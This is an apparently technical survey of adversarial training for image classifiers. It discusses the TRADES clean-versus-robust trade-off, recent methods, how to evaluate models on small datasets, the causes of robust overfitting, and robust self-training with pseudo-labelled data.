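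TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from the identity

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an allowed alteration can turn into mistakes. Unlike susceptibility, it leaves out inputs that were wrong from the start, so the sum is exact. The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

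$$\underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{clean loss}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \sum_k p(k\mid x)\log\frac{p(k\mid x)}{p(k\mid x+\delta)}}_{\text{penalty for changed predictions}}$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the attack leaves every probability unchanged and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. PGD searches for the alteration that maximizes this divergence. It must start from a slightly shifted image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities.

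Two models classify the same image of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". Model A is fairly confident on the clean image, but the attack fools it. Model B is less confident on the clean image but still answers correctly under attack. The losses below assume that the same alteration to the image is the worst one under every loss.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat", clean image | 80% | 60% |
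| Probability of "cat", attacked image | 47% | 55% |
| Clean loss | 0.223 | 0.511 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.755 | 0.598 |
| Half-and-half mix | 0.489 | 0.554 |
| KL divergence | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.454 | 0.516 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.607 | 0.541 |

At β = 1, model A has the lower loss, so training would favour it even though the attack succeeds against it. At β = 6, model B has a much lower loss. The two models' losses are equal at a β of about 1.3. The mixed loss is lower for A at λ = 0.5 and for B at λ = 1.

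The adversarial loss pushes the model's prediction for an attacked image towards the true label, while the TRADES penalty pushes it towards the model's prediction for the clean image. If the model confidently and wrongly predicts "dog" for both images, there is no penalty, and only the clean loss corrects the mistake. If β is very large, the total loss can be lowest when the model gives every image the same answer. Zhang and colleagues describe an artificial task where this happens and half the answers are wrong. Their theory also doesn't give a value for β, because the practical loss omits a transformation that the theorem requires and uses β to compensate.

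Zhang and colleagues therefore varied β and got these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and 20-step PGD as the test attack.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. The right value depends on the task, since on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

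The best balance also depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker, overall accuracy is $(1-q)$ times clean accuracy plus $q$ times robust accuracy. By this measure, β = 5 beats β = 1 only if more than 47% of inputs are attacks. A user who expects serious harm from even one successful attack would give robust accuracy more weight than this formula does.

A β that worked on ten classes may not suit two hundred. *THAT* (2021) points out that the KL penalty adds up contributions from every class, so a large number of very unlikely classes can dominate it.

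### Budgets that vary by example

Some methods set the size of the adversarial perturbation, or the weight in the loss, separately for each training image. They differ in which images they emphasize. GAIRAT gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, whereas MMA uses smaller perturbations for hard images.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, collected published CIFAR-10 results for MMA and GAIRAT, using a PreActResNet-18 with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. MMA had 85.5% clean and 37.2% robust accuracy, and GAIRAT had 78.7% and 37.7%. Ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights had 83.5% and 49.9%. Training details differed between the source papers, but the gap of about 12 points in robust accuracy is still large enough to take seriously.

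In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much images near the boundary matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images that the model classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. When they altered these images with only a tenth of the budget, or not at all, robustness hardly changed but clean accuracy did. Reducing the alterations of all the other images made the model much less robust. This suggests that the most fragile images can be altered less with little loss of robustness, at least when there are 50,000 training images. With 500, the model has far fewer other images to learn robustness from, so the result may not hold.

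### A new point or a better curve

Changing β moves a model along a trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. A method improves the curve only if it gives higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, or higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

A single pair of clean and robust accuracies doesn't show whether a new method improves the trade-off or only moves along it. Suppose a new method has 83.8% clean and 49.7% robust accuracy. Compared with TRADES at β = 1, it gains five points of robust accuracy and loses about three points of clean accuracy, but TRADES reaches the same pair of accuracies when β is raised to 3.

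Averaging the two accuracies doesn't solve the problem, although Wang and Liu measure the trade-off this way, as does *Robust Alignment*. In the table above, the average rises from 65.8% to 66.7% when β goes from 1 to 3, even though the method stays the same. Averaging also amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacks.

The evidence for a method is stronger if it beats its baseline on both clean and robust accuracy, but the baseline may have been poorly tuned. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training reaches 44.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in *Generalist++* and 46.7% in Wang and Liu's paper. That difference is larger than most of the gains that new methods report.

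### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 gain

The table gives the results of four recent methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each next to its own baseline.

| Method | Baseline | Test attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT (*Robust Alignment*) | adversarial training | AutoAttack | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| RPAT (Wang and Liu) | adversarial training | AutoAttack | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
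| Generalist-D (*Generalist++*) | adversarial training | AutoAttack | 84.32% → 89.09% | 44.37% → 46.07% |
| CA-AT (Xue and colleagues) | half-and-half mix | PGD | 82.39% → 86.59% | 47.03% → 74.42% |

RAAT combines the smaller budget for fragile images with a new penalty. It makes two augmented copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. It then penalizes the model when its prediction for the blend differs from the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5% and robust accuracy from 25.0% to 25.7%. Consistency-AT, an older method, is a fairer comparison because it also trains on two augmented copies. Compared with Consistency-AT, RAAT gains only 0.3 points of clean and 0.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about as much as the results varied between its three training runs.

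RPAT uses a penalty to make a network's output scores change evenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one, so that half the alteration produces half the change. Wang and Liu proposed it after finding that, in an adversarially trained network, the attack changed the scores less on images where it succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that the network has learned the hard images too well, to the point of ignoring useful information in the alterations. A simpler possible reason is that when the network is unsure about an image, a small change in the scores is enough to flip the answer.

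The gains from RPAT depend on the method it is added to. Adding it to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 0.35 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.15. Adding it to another method, MART, lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.3. Adding it to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-100 raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.1. Some of these changes could be moves along the existing trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy.

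Wang and Liu also added RPAT to ReBAT, a strong recent method, and reported 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. *Robust Alignment*, which has the same first author, lists 82.27% and 50.75% for what appears to be the same combination, without most of the original gain.

Generalist-D has the largest gain among the three methods with AutoAttack results. It trains two copies of the network, one on clean images and one on attacked images, and keeps a running average of their weights. After 75 epochs (passes through the training set), it resets both copies to this average every five epochs. With a larger network, a Wide ResNet, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.0% and robust accuracy from 46.1% to 52.9%. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Generalist-D gained 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255,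 a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9%.

Part of this may come from averaging weights, which can help ordinary adversarial training too. But the clean accuracy of 89.1% is also higher than with the half-and-half mix or TRADES at β = 1, both of which have about six points less robust accuracy. This is reasonable evidence of a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

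CA-AT changes how the clean and adversarial gradients combine. If the angle between them is small enough, it follows the clean gradient alone. Otherwise, it adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the angle down to a chosen limit. Xue and colleagues say this prevents training from getting stuck when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. By their formula, however, the combined gradient is zero in that case. The half-and-half mix is also zero there if the gradients are equally long.

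Xue and colleagues rightly compare the methods by varying the setting of each and plotting whole curves, but the attacks are the weak point of their comparison. When they raised the test budget from 8/255 to 32/255, the PGD accuracy of the CA-AT network fell only from 74.4% to 70.3%. An attacker who can change every pixel value by an eighth of the full range should do far more damage than that, so PGD probably missed alterations that would have fooled the network. In the preprint of the same paper, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) report 35.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for the same setting. The half-and-half network in *Generalist++* had higher clean and robust accuracy than the CA-AT network, though its training differed in other ways.

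The preprint cites a test with the gradient-free Square Attack as evidence that the gain is real, but the attack was too weak to establish this, because even a network with standard training kept 70.3% accuracy against it.

None of the four papers varies the number of training images in its main comparisons. CIFAR-100 has few images per class, but 50,000 in total. The closest to a small-data test is Xue and colleagues' fine-tuning of a large pretrained network on photographs of bird species and dog breeds. The bird dataset has about 30 training images per class. CA-AT gave a better curve than the mixed loss there, but each curve had just three points, and the network had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. It is unknown how these methods would perform on a few hundred images without such pretraining.

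### What 200 held-out images can show

A small dataset also leaves few images for testing. If a model's true robust accuracy is 50%, the standard error of a measurement on $n$ images is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}$. For 200 images this is 3.5 points, so the measured value will usually fall between 43% and 57%. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 it is half a point. Most of the gains in the table above would be too small to detect with 200 images.

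Testing both models on the same images helps, because the comparison then depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that under attack model A alone is right on 18 of the 200 images and model B alone is right on 12. Model A's robust accuracy is then 3 points higher. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any of these 30 images, and a split at least as uneven as 18–12 would occur about 36% of the time (an exact paired test, p ≈ 0.36). The difference could therefore easily be due to chance.

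With 30 disagreements, reaching the usual 5% significance threshold would require a split of at least 21–9, a difference of 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points would require about 1,300 images, if the models disagreed at the same rate.

Trying many settings makes this worse. If twelve equally good models disagree with one another as often as A and B do, the best of them will score about 3 points above their average by luck alone. The winner must therefore be measured again on images that were not used to choose it.

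Training also adds noise. Repeating it with different random seeds shows only part of that noise, because every run uses the same training images. With 300 training images, the result may depend heavily on which 300 they are. More training runs also can't make up for a small test set, since every run is evaluated on the same test images.

### A procedure for a small dataset

1. Set aside two groups of labelled images, one for choosing the settings and one for the final measurement. Train a standard model on the rest, with the same network, pretraining and augmentation that the adversarial runs will use.
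2. Train with TRADES at a few budgets and a few values of β, for example a quarter, half and all of the budget expected in use, with β at 0.5, 1, 3 and 6. Choose the checkpoint by the same rule each time, because robust accuracy can fall late in training. Test every model at the full expected budget, with AutoAttack if the threat is norm-bounded.
3. Repeat the most promising settings and the standard baseline over several seeds and several random subsets of the training images. If the order of two settings keeps changing, treat them as tied.
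4. Plot clean against robust accuracy for all the models. Decide how much clean accuracy is worth giving up, then compare the remaining candidates image by image with the paired test. If the test can't separate them, take the one with the higher clean accuracy or the cheaper training.
5. Measure the chosen model and the standard baseline on the second group of images, and report clean error and susceptibility separately.

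Robust error alone doesn't show why a model fails. In Clarysse and colleagues' experiment with 500 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training lowered susceptibility but raised both clean and robust error. Someone who saw only the robust error might have raised β or the budget, when the main problem was the higher clean error. The first things to try there would be a smaller budget, a lower β or more labelled images. If clean error is low and susceptibility is high, a larger β is worth trying, and another evaluation on the same held-out images will show whether it helped.

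## Why does robust accuracy fall when adversarial training runs too long?

The choice of which saved version of the network, or checkpoint, to keep can matter more than any of the settings in the previous section. In standard training, people usually train for as long as they can, because test error rarely gets worse. But Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, past a certain point, robust error keeps falling on the training images but rises on test images. They call this robust overfitting.

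Their main example is a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The whole increase in robust error therefore came from boundary error (correct answers that an attack can overturn), which rose from 29.3% to 38.0%.

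The same thing happened on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, best → final | Clean error, same checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% → 26.4% | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% → 31.1% | 11.3% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
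| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% → 62.5% | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 63.0% → 94.8% | 40.1% → 63.2% |

The ImageNet rows in the table are the least reliable. Rice and colleagues started with networks that another group had released and trained them further, and the final errors varied a lot from epoch to epoch. Their paper also gives three different ℓ2 budgets for ImageNet, and the table uses the one from the training details. On SVHN, robust accuracy began to fall before any cut in the learning rate, so such cuts can't be the only trigger.

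Robust overfitting is a gradual decline in robust accuracy under the same attack used in training. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that can happen in single-step training.

### Early stopping and the alternatives

The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint. Early stopping also explains much of the apparent progress in the field. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, an apparently large improvement on ordinary PGD training. With the same architecture and 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% by stopping PGD training early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Most of the improvement came from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with a late PGD one.

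They then tried other common cures for overfitting on a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, choosing the best setting for each.

| Remedy | Final robust error | Best robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with 1,000 held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (hides a square of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
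| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images labelled by a standard model | 47.1% | 40.2% |

For early stopping, the "final" figure is the error of the checkpoint chosen using held-out images. None of the other remedies had a lower final error than early stopping. Only adding the extra images to early stopping gave a clear improvement over early stopping alone.

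Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't help either. They smoothed the error curve, but robust error still rose late in training, and its lowest point was higher than with abrupt cuts to the learning rate. A short schedule can avoid the problem. FGSM training for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, ended at 53.2% robust error, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. The length still has to be chosen carefully, because the network is undertrained after too few epochs and overfits again after too many.

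Shrinking the network is a poor way to prevent this drop, even though having too many parameters is an obvious possible cause. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many different widths, and robust accuracy fell late in training at every width. Beyond a certain width, larger networks did better at both their best and their final checkpoints.

### What it costs to choose a checkpoint

The "best" errors above are the lowest measured on the test set. Choosing a checkpoint this way makes it look more robust than it is. If any two of 20 equally robust checkpoints disagree on 15% of the test images, the best measured robust accuracy will be about half a percentage point too high with 10,000 test images and about 3.6 points too high with 200.

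Choosing a checkpoint with a separate validation set avoids most of the drop in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and picked the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, 0.2 points above the lowest of any checkpoint.

Those 1,000 images were 2% of the training set. With only 500 labelled images, holding out even 100 removes a fifth of the training data, and 100 images still give only a rough measurement. If two checkpoints differ by 8 points in true robust accuracy and disagree on a fifth of all images, a comparison on 100 held-out images will rank them wrongly about 3% of the time. If they differ by only 2 points, it will rank them wrongly about a third of the time. A small validation set can help avoid the worst of the decline, but it can't identify the exact best epoch.

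One way to train on the held-out labeled images too is to use them first to choose the number of epochs, then retrain on all the labeled images for that many epochs. This doubles the training compute and assumes that adding the held-out images barely changes the best stopping point.

### Memorised hard examples

One explanation is that the network first learns patterns the images share and later memorises the images that don't fit them. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their loss under attack, averaged over all of training. The easiest images in each class looked much alike, while the hardest were more varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

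They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs separately on three sets of 10,000 images, each with equal numbers from every class. With PGD training, robust test accuracy fell late in training on random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images, training failed and the overfitting was more severe. The sets were the same size, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. Standard training on the hardest images still gave useful test accuracy, so these images are especially harmful when combined with a strong attack.

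When Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the loss on easy images fell first. Later, the loss on hard images fell fastest, and robust test error rose at the same time. In their analysis of a linear model, training on harder examples leads to higher robust error than training on easier ones, and the difference grows with the perturbation budget.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to their current loss. Removing small-loss images, starting at the beginning of training, prevented the decline in robust accuracy, but removing large-loss images just before the decline usually starts did not. Most of the damage came from images whose loss fell to a low level after the learning rate was cut.

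The two results may be compatible, because the groups define difficulty differently. If an image's loss stays high for 100 epochs and falls only once the network memorises it, its average loss is high, so Liu and colleagues would call it hard. By the end its loss is small, so Yu and colleagues would remove it. If both results reflect such images, the harm comes from pushing their loss close to zero, but neither group checked directly whether they were looking at the same images.

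Wrong labels probably contribute to the fall. If about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fits its label at 8/255, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, then a network that fits every attacked training image has learned some labels that a person would reject. Smaller budgets should produce fewer such images, which agrees with another experiment by Yu and colleagues. They trained networks at budgets from 0 to 10/255, tested each at its own budget, and found no robust overfitting at small budgets but strong overfitting at large ones. Liu and colleagues also found that larger budgets made overfitting worse.

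### Sharp minima and averaged weights

Another suspected cause is the shape of the loss surface, which gives the training loss for every possible setting of the weights. In a review of earlier work, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists sharp loss surfaces and memorisation as key factors, and reports that early stopping and weight averaging only partly solve the problem.

The idea is that a network in a sharp minimum fits the training images well, but its loss rises steeply if the weights change even slightly. For example, a sharp minimum might have a loss of $0.1 + 50d^2$ at a distance $d$ from its lowest point, and a flat one a loss of $0.2 + 2d^2$. Ordinary training favors the sharp minimum because its lowest loss is 0.1 rather than 0.2. But at a distance of 0.1, the loss is 0.60 for the sharp minimum and 0.22 for the flat one. New images shift the loss surface a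 little, so the flat minimum may do better on them.

Flatness methods build this test into training. A typical version, weight perturbation, repeats four steps for each batch:

1. Attack the images in the usual way.
2. Find a small change to the weights that raises the loss on the attacked images.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

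Weight averaging takes less computation because it doesn't change the training updates. After each update, it multiplies a stored copy of the weights by, say, 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the current weights. The stored copy is the network we test and use. While the current weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, their average stays nearer the middle. But if the weights drift steadily towards memorising the training set, the average follows them with a delay, so early stopping is still useful.

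In Wang and Liu's CIFAR-10 results, ordinary adversarial training reaches 49.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with averaged weights and 46.7% without. The two figures come from different training set-ups, so the gain of about three points from averaging is only a rough estimate.

On a small dataset, the averaging rate needs adjusting. A factor of 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates. With batches of 128, that is about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 but 250 epochs on 500 images, which is longer than most training runs.

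Yu and colleagues' remedy gives some reason to doubt that sharpness is the root cause. They set a minimum loss and intervene whenever an image's loss falls below it. One version rescales the loss on those images, and the other perturbs the weights to raise it. They report that both versions eliminated robust overfitting and improved robust accuracy. Rescaling the loss doesn't search for flat minima, so the benefit may come from keeping the loss from getting too small, and weight perturbation may work partly for the same reason.

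### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network stops using features that several classes share. For example, automobiles and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel in an image of an automobile also raises the score for "truck", even though the training label assigns all the probability to "automobile". Once the loss is low, the network can lower it further by no longer using wheels. But wheels also distinguish automobiles from birds and frogs, so the network becomes easier to attack without them.

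To measure this, Wei and colleagues split each class score into the contributions of the features in the network's last layer. They averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class and computed how similar the averages were for every pair of classes. They then added up the positive similarities, which can total at most 90 for ten classes.

| Training budget | Shared-feature score, epoch 10 → best → last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 → best → last |
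|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 → 25.6 → 9.0 | 36.9% → 47.8% → 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 → 18.9 → 8.7 | 29.8% → 38.7% → 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 → 17.5 → 8.4 | 23.8% → 31.3% → 28.1% |

The score rises and falls with robust accuracy. Wei and colleagues found the same drop on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget, and in a small vision transformer. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the score hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints.

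They also argue from the table that robust overfitting weakens above 8/255 because the network learns fewer shared features in the first place. The late drop shrinks from 5.3 points to 4.6 and then 3.2, but it stays between 10% and 12% of the best robust accuracy, so the effect of very large budgets is less clear than it appears from the raw numbers.

Their theory is weaker than their measurements. It describes a linear classifier for three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Working through their loss gives the weights

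$$w_{\text{own}} \propto \mu - 2\varepsilon \qquad\qquad w_{\text{shared}} \propto \max\!\Big(0,\; \mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\varepsilon\Big)$$

The $2\varepsilon$ arises because the attacker can lower the true class's feature by $\varepsilon$ and raise a rival's by $\varepsilon$. The extra term for shared features appears because the classifier must beat the stronger of two rival classes. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, training drops the shared features once the budget exceeds 0.36.

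Wei and colleagues prove that shared features would still have helped, but their theorem covers only one rival class at a time. At a budget of 0.4, weighting the shared features equally with the others raises robust accuracy against a single rival from 66% to 71%. Classification requires beating both rivals at once, and by that measure the same change lowers robust accuracy from 66% to 57%. In this model, then, training discards the shared features when they no longer help.

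Results with soft labels give better support for the shared-feature explanation. In distillation, a teacher network supplies labels such as "80% automobile, 15% truck", which don't penalise the network for detecting features that both classes share, such as wheels. Wei and colleagues found that the shared-feature score and robust accuracy both held up late in training with such labels, and they cite a rise in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10. However, soft labels also make it harder to memorise individual images, so this result fits the memorisation explanation equally well.

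### Why clean accuracy survives

Any explanation also has to account for why clean accuracy barely falls. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023; ICML 2025), Li and Li show how a network can do well on clean test images and attacked training images but fail on attacked test images. They use "robust overfitting" to mean this gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, whereas Rice and colleagues use it to mean the decline in robust test accuracy as training continues.

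Their construction starts with an ordinary accurate classifier that attacks can easily fool. It adds a region the size of the perturbation budget around each training image, and the classifier returns that image's stored label anywhere inside the region. Every attacked training image falls inside one of these regions, so robust training accuracy is perfect. New images almost never fall inside one, so the classifier still labels them correctly when they are clean and is just as easy to fool when they are attacked.

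Memorising $N$ images with $D$ pixel values each takes about $ND$ extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 needs about 154 million, but 500 images of the same size need only 1.5 million, so a small training set takes far fewer parameters to memorise. A classifier that is robust on new images can need a number of parameters exponential in $D$. This exponential requirement holds only for the worst possible data, and the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard show that photographs need fewer parameters.

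Li and Li also prove that training can lead to such a memorising network. In their artificial data, one patch of each image contains the class signal and the other patches contain noise. The attack weakens only the signal, and removes nearly all of it. A two-layer network then goes through three phases:

1. It learns part of the signal, which is enough to classify clean images.
2. Its learning of the signal stalls, because so little of the signal survives the attack.
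3. It memorises the noise in each training image, which the attack leaves alone.

At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about one half. This resembles the effect of the directed attacks that Clarysse and colleagues studied, which pushed the classifier towards noise by hiding the signal during training. The theorem covers only the end of training, so it doesn't prove that robust test accuracy peaks and then declines.

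Their simulation adds little support. With 20 training examples, the network had 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But the signal had length 10 and the attack budget was also 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have had more than 50% robust accuracy. We therefore can't tell whether robust accuracy was low because the network memorised the training examples or because the task was impossible.

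### Is the attacker maximising the wrong thing?

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) attribute the decline in robust accuracy to the training objective. Ordinary adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy loss that the network minimises. Minimising this loss makes sense for the network because a low loss guarantees few mistakes, but maximising it doesn't make sense for the attacker because a high loss doesn't guarantee a mistake.

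Suppose an attacker can choose between two alterations of an image with ten possible classes. After the first, the model gives the true class a probability of 11%, one rival 9% and the others 10% each, so its answer is still right and the loss is 2.21. The second makes the answer wrong, with the true class at 49% and a rival at 51%, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the first alteration, even though it doesn't cause an error.

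Robey and colleagues change the attacker's objective. For each wrong class, the attacker runs a separate search for the alteration that raises that class's score furthest above the true class's score, then uses the most successful of these alterations. The network still minimises cross-entropy on the altered image. This requires nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, they report robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, with no robust overfitting. They conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong objective. The experiment supports the claim that their method avoids the decline on this dataset, but the broader conclusion is doubtful because Yu and colleagues also report eliminating robust overfitting while keeping the usual attack.

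A task with only two classes would be a useful test of whether the attacker's objective causes the decline in robust accuracy. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss rises exactly when the wrong class's score rises relative to the true class's, so the same perturbation maximizes both the loss and the gap between the scores. If robust accuracy still fell late in training, the attacker's objective could not be the cause.

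### When overfitting does no harm

Fitting the training data almost perfectly doesn't always hurt. Theorists call it benign overfitting when a model does this and still performs well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that it can happen in adversarial training of a simplified two-layer transformer. As in Li and Li's model, each input has one patch with the class signal $\mu$ and several patches of noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is

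$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

Two conditions matter most. The number of training examples times $\text{SNR}^2$ must exceed some constant, so halving the signal-to-noise ratio quadruples the number of examples needed. And the budget $\varepsilon$ must be small compared with the signal. The robust test error is then at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\, d\,\text{SNR}^2\big(1 - \varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big)^2\Big)$$

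for some constant $C$. At somewhat larger budgets, the transformer's attention mechanism stops learning which patch holds the signal. The network then behaves like a linear model, which needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio or more examples. Once the budget reaches the length of the signal, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

The size of the attack largely explains why this result differs so much from Li and Li's. In the transformer experiments on artificial data, the base attack had a budget of 5% of the signal's length, whereas Li and Li's attack removed almost all of the signal. The networks also differ, so attack size may not be the only reason.

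The theory probably doesn't cover ordinary training on CIFAR-10. It requires $d$ to be larger than the square of the number of examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, which would allow only about 55 examples, and other factors lower that limit further. The theory's artificial data also contains no ambiguous or mislabelled examples, which Liu and colleagues found among the hardest images. The small vision transformer that Wei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 lost shared features late in training, just as the convolutional networks did.

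### Does a smaller training set make it worse?

Very few experiments vary the size of the training set and track robust accuracy during training. The transformer paper did so on artificial data with 2 to 22 examples. Training longer improved robust accuracy only with enough examples and a strong enough signal. Liu and colleagues enlarged a CIFAR-10 training set step by step, starting with the easiest images. More images helped, but only with early stopping. Because the added images were also harder, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

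Raghunathan and colleagues trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs each, but they compared clean accuracy. None of the papers in this group plots the drop from best to final robust accuracy for random subsets of, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images. Li and Li's parameter count suggests that small sets are easier to memorise, which would make robust accuracy start to fall sooner, but none of these papers has measured whether it does.

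A stopping point chosen on the full CIFAR-10 dataset is a poor guide for a small dataset. With batches of 128, 200 epochs amount to about 78,000 weight updates on 50,000 images but only 800 on 500 images. It is safer to save checkpoints throughout training and measure robust error on held-out images at each one.

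## Can unlabelled, generated or pretraining data make up for missing labels?

Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for robust overfitting, and only adding images labelled by a standard network clearly improved on early stopping. This is promising for someone with few labels, because unlabelled images are usually much cheaper to collect. Generated images and pretrained models can also supply information that a small labelled set lacks.

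### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call the method robust self-training.

1. Train a standard model on the $n$ labelled images, without any attack.
2. Let this model label the $\tilde n$ unlabelled images. Its answers $\tilde y_j$ are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets by minimising

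$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

In their main experiments, $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the TRADES loss. The weight $w$ can make pseudo-labelled images count for less than labelled ones. The first model only has to label clean images, so it gets standard training, which usually gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training.

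The argument for the method is that a robust model must give the same answer for every allowed alteration of an image, and it can learn this from images without labels. Labels are needed to learn which answer is right, but a standard model can often learn that from far fewer examples than robustness requires.

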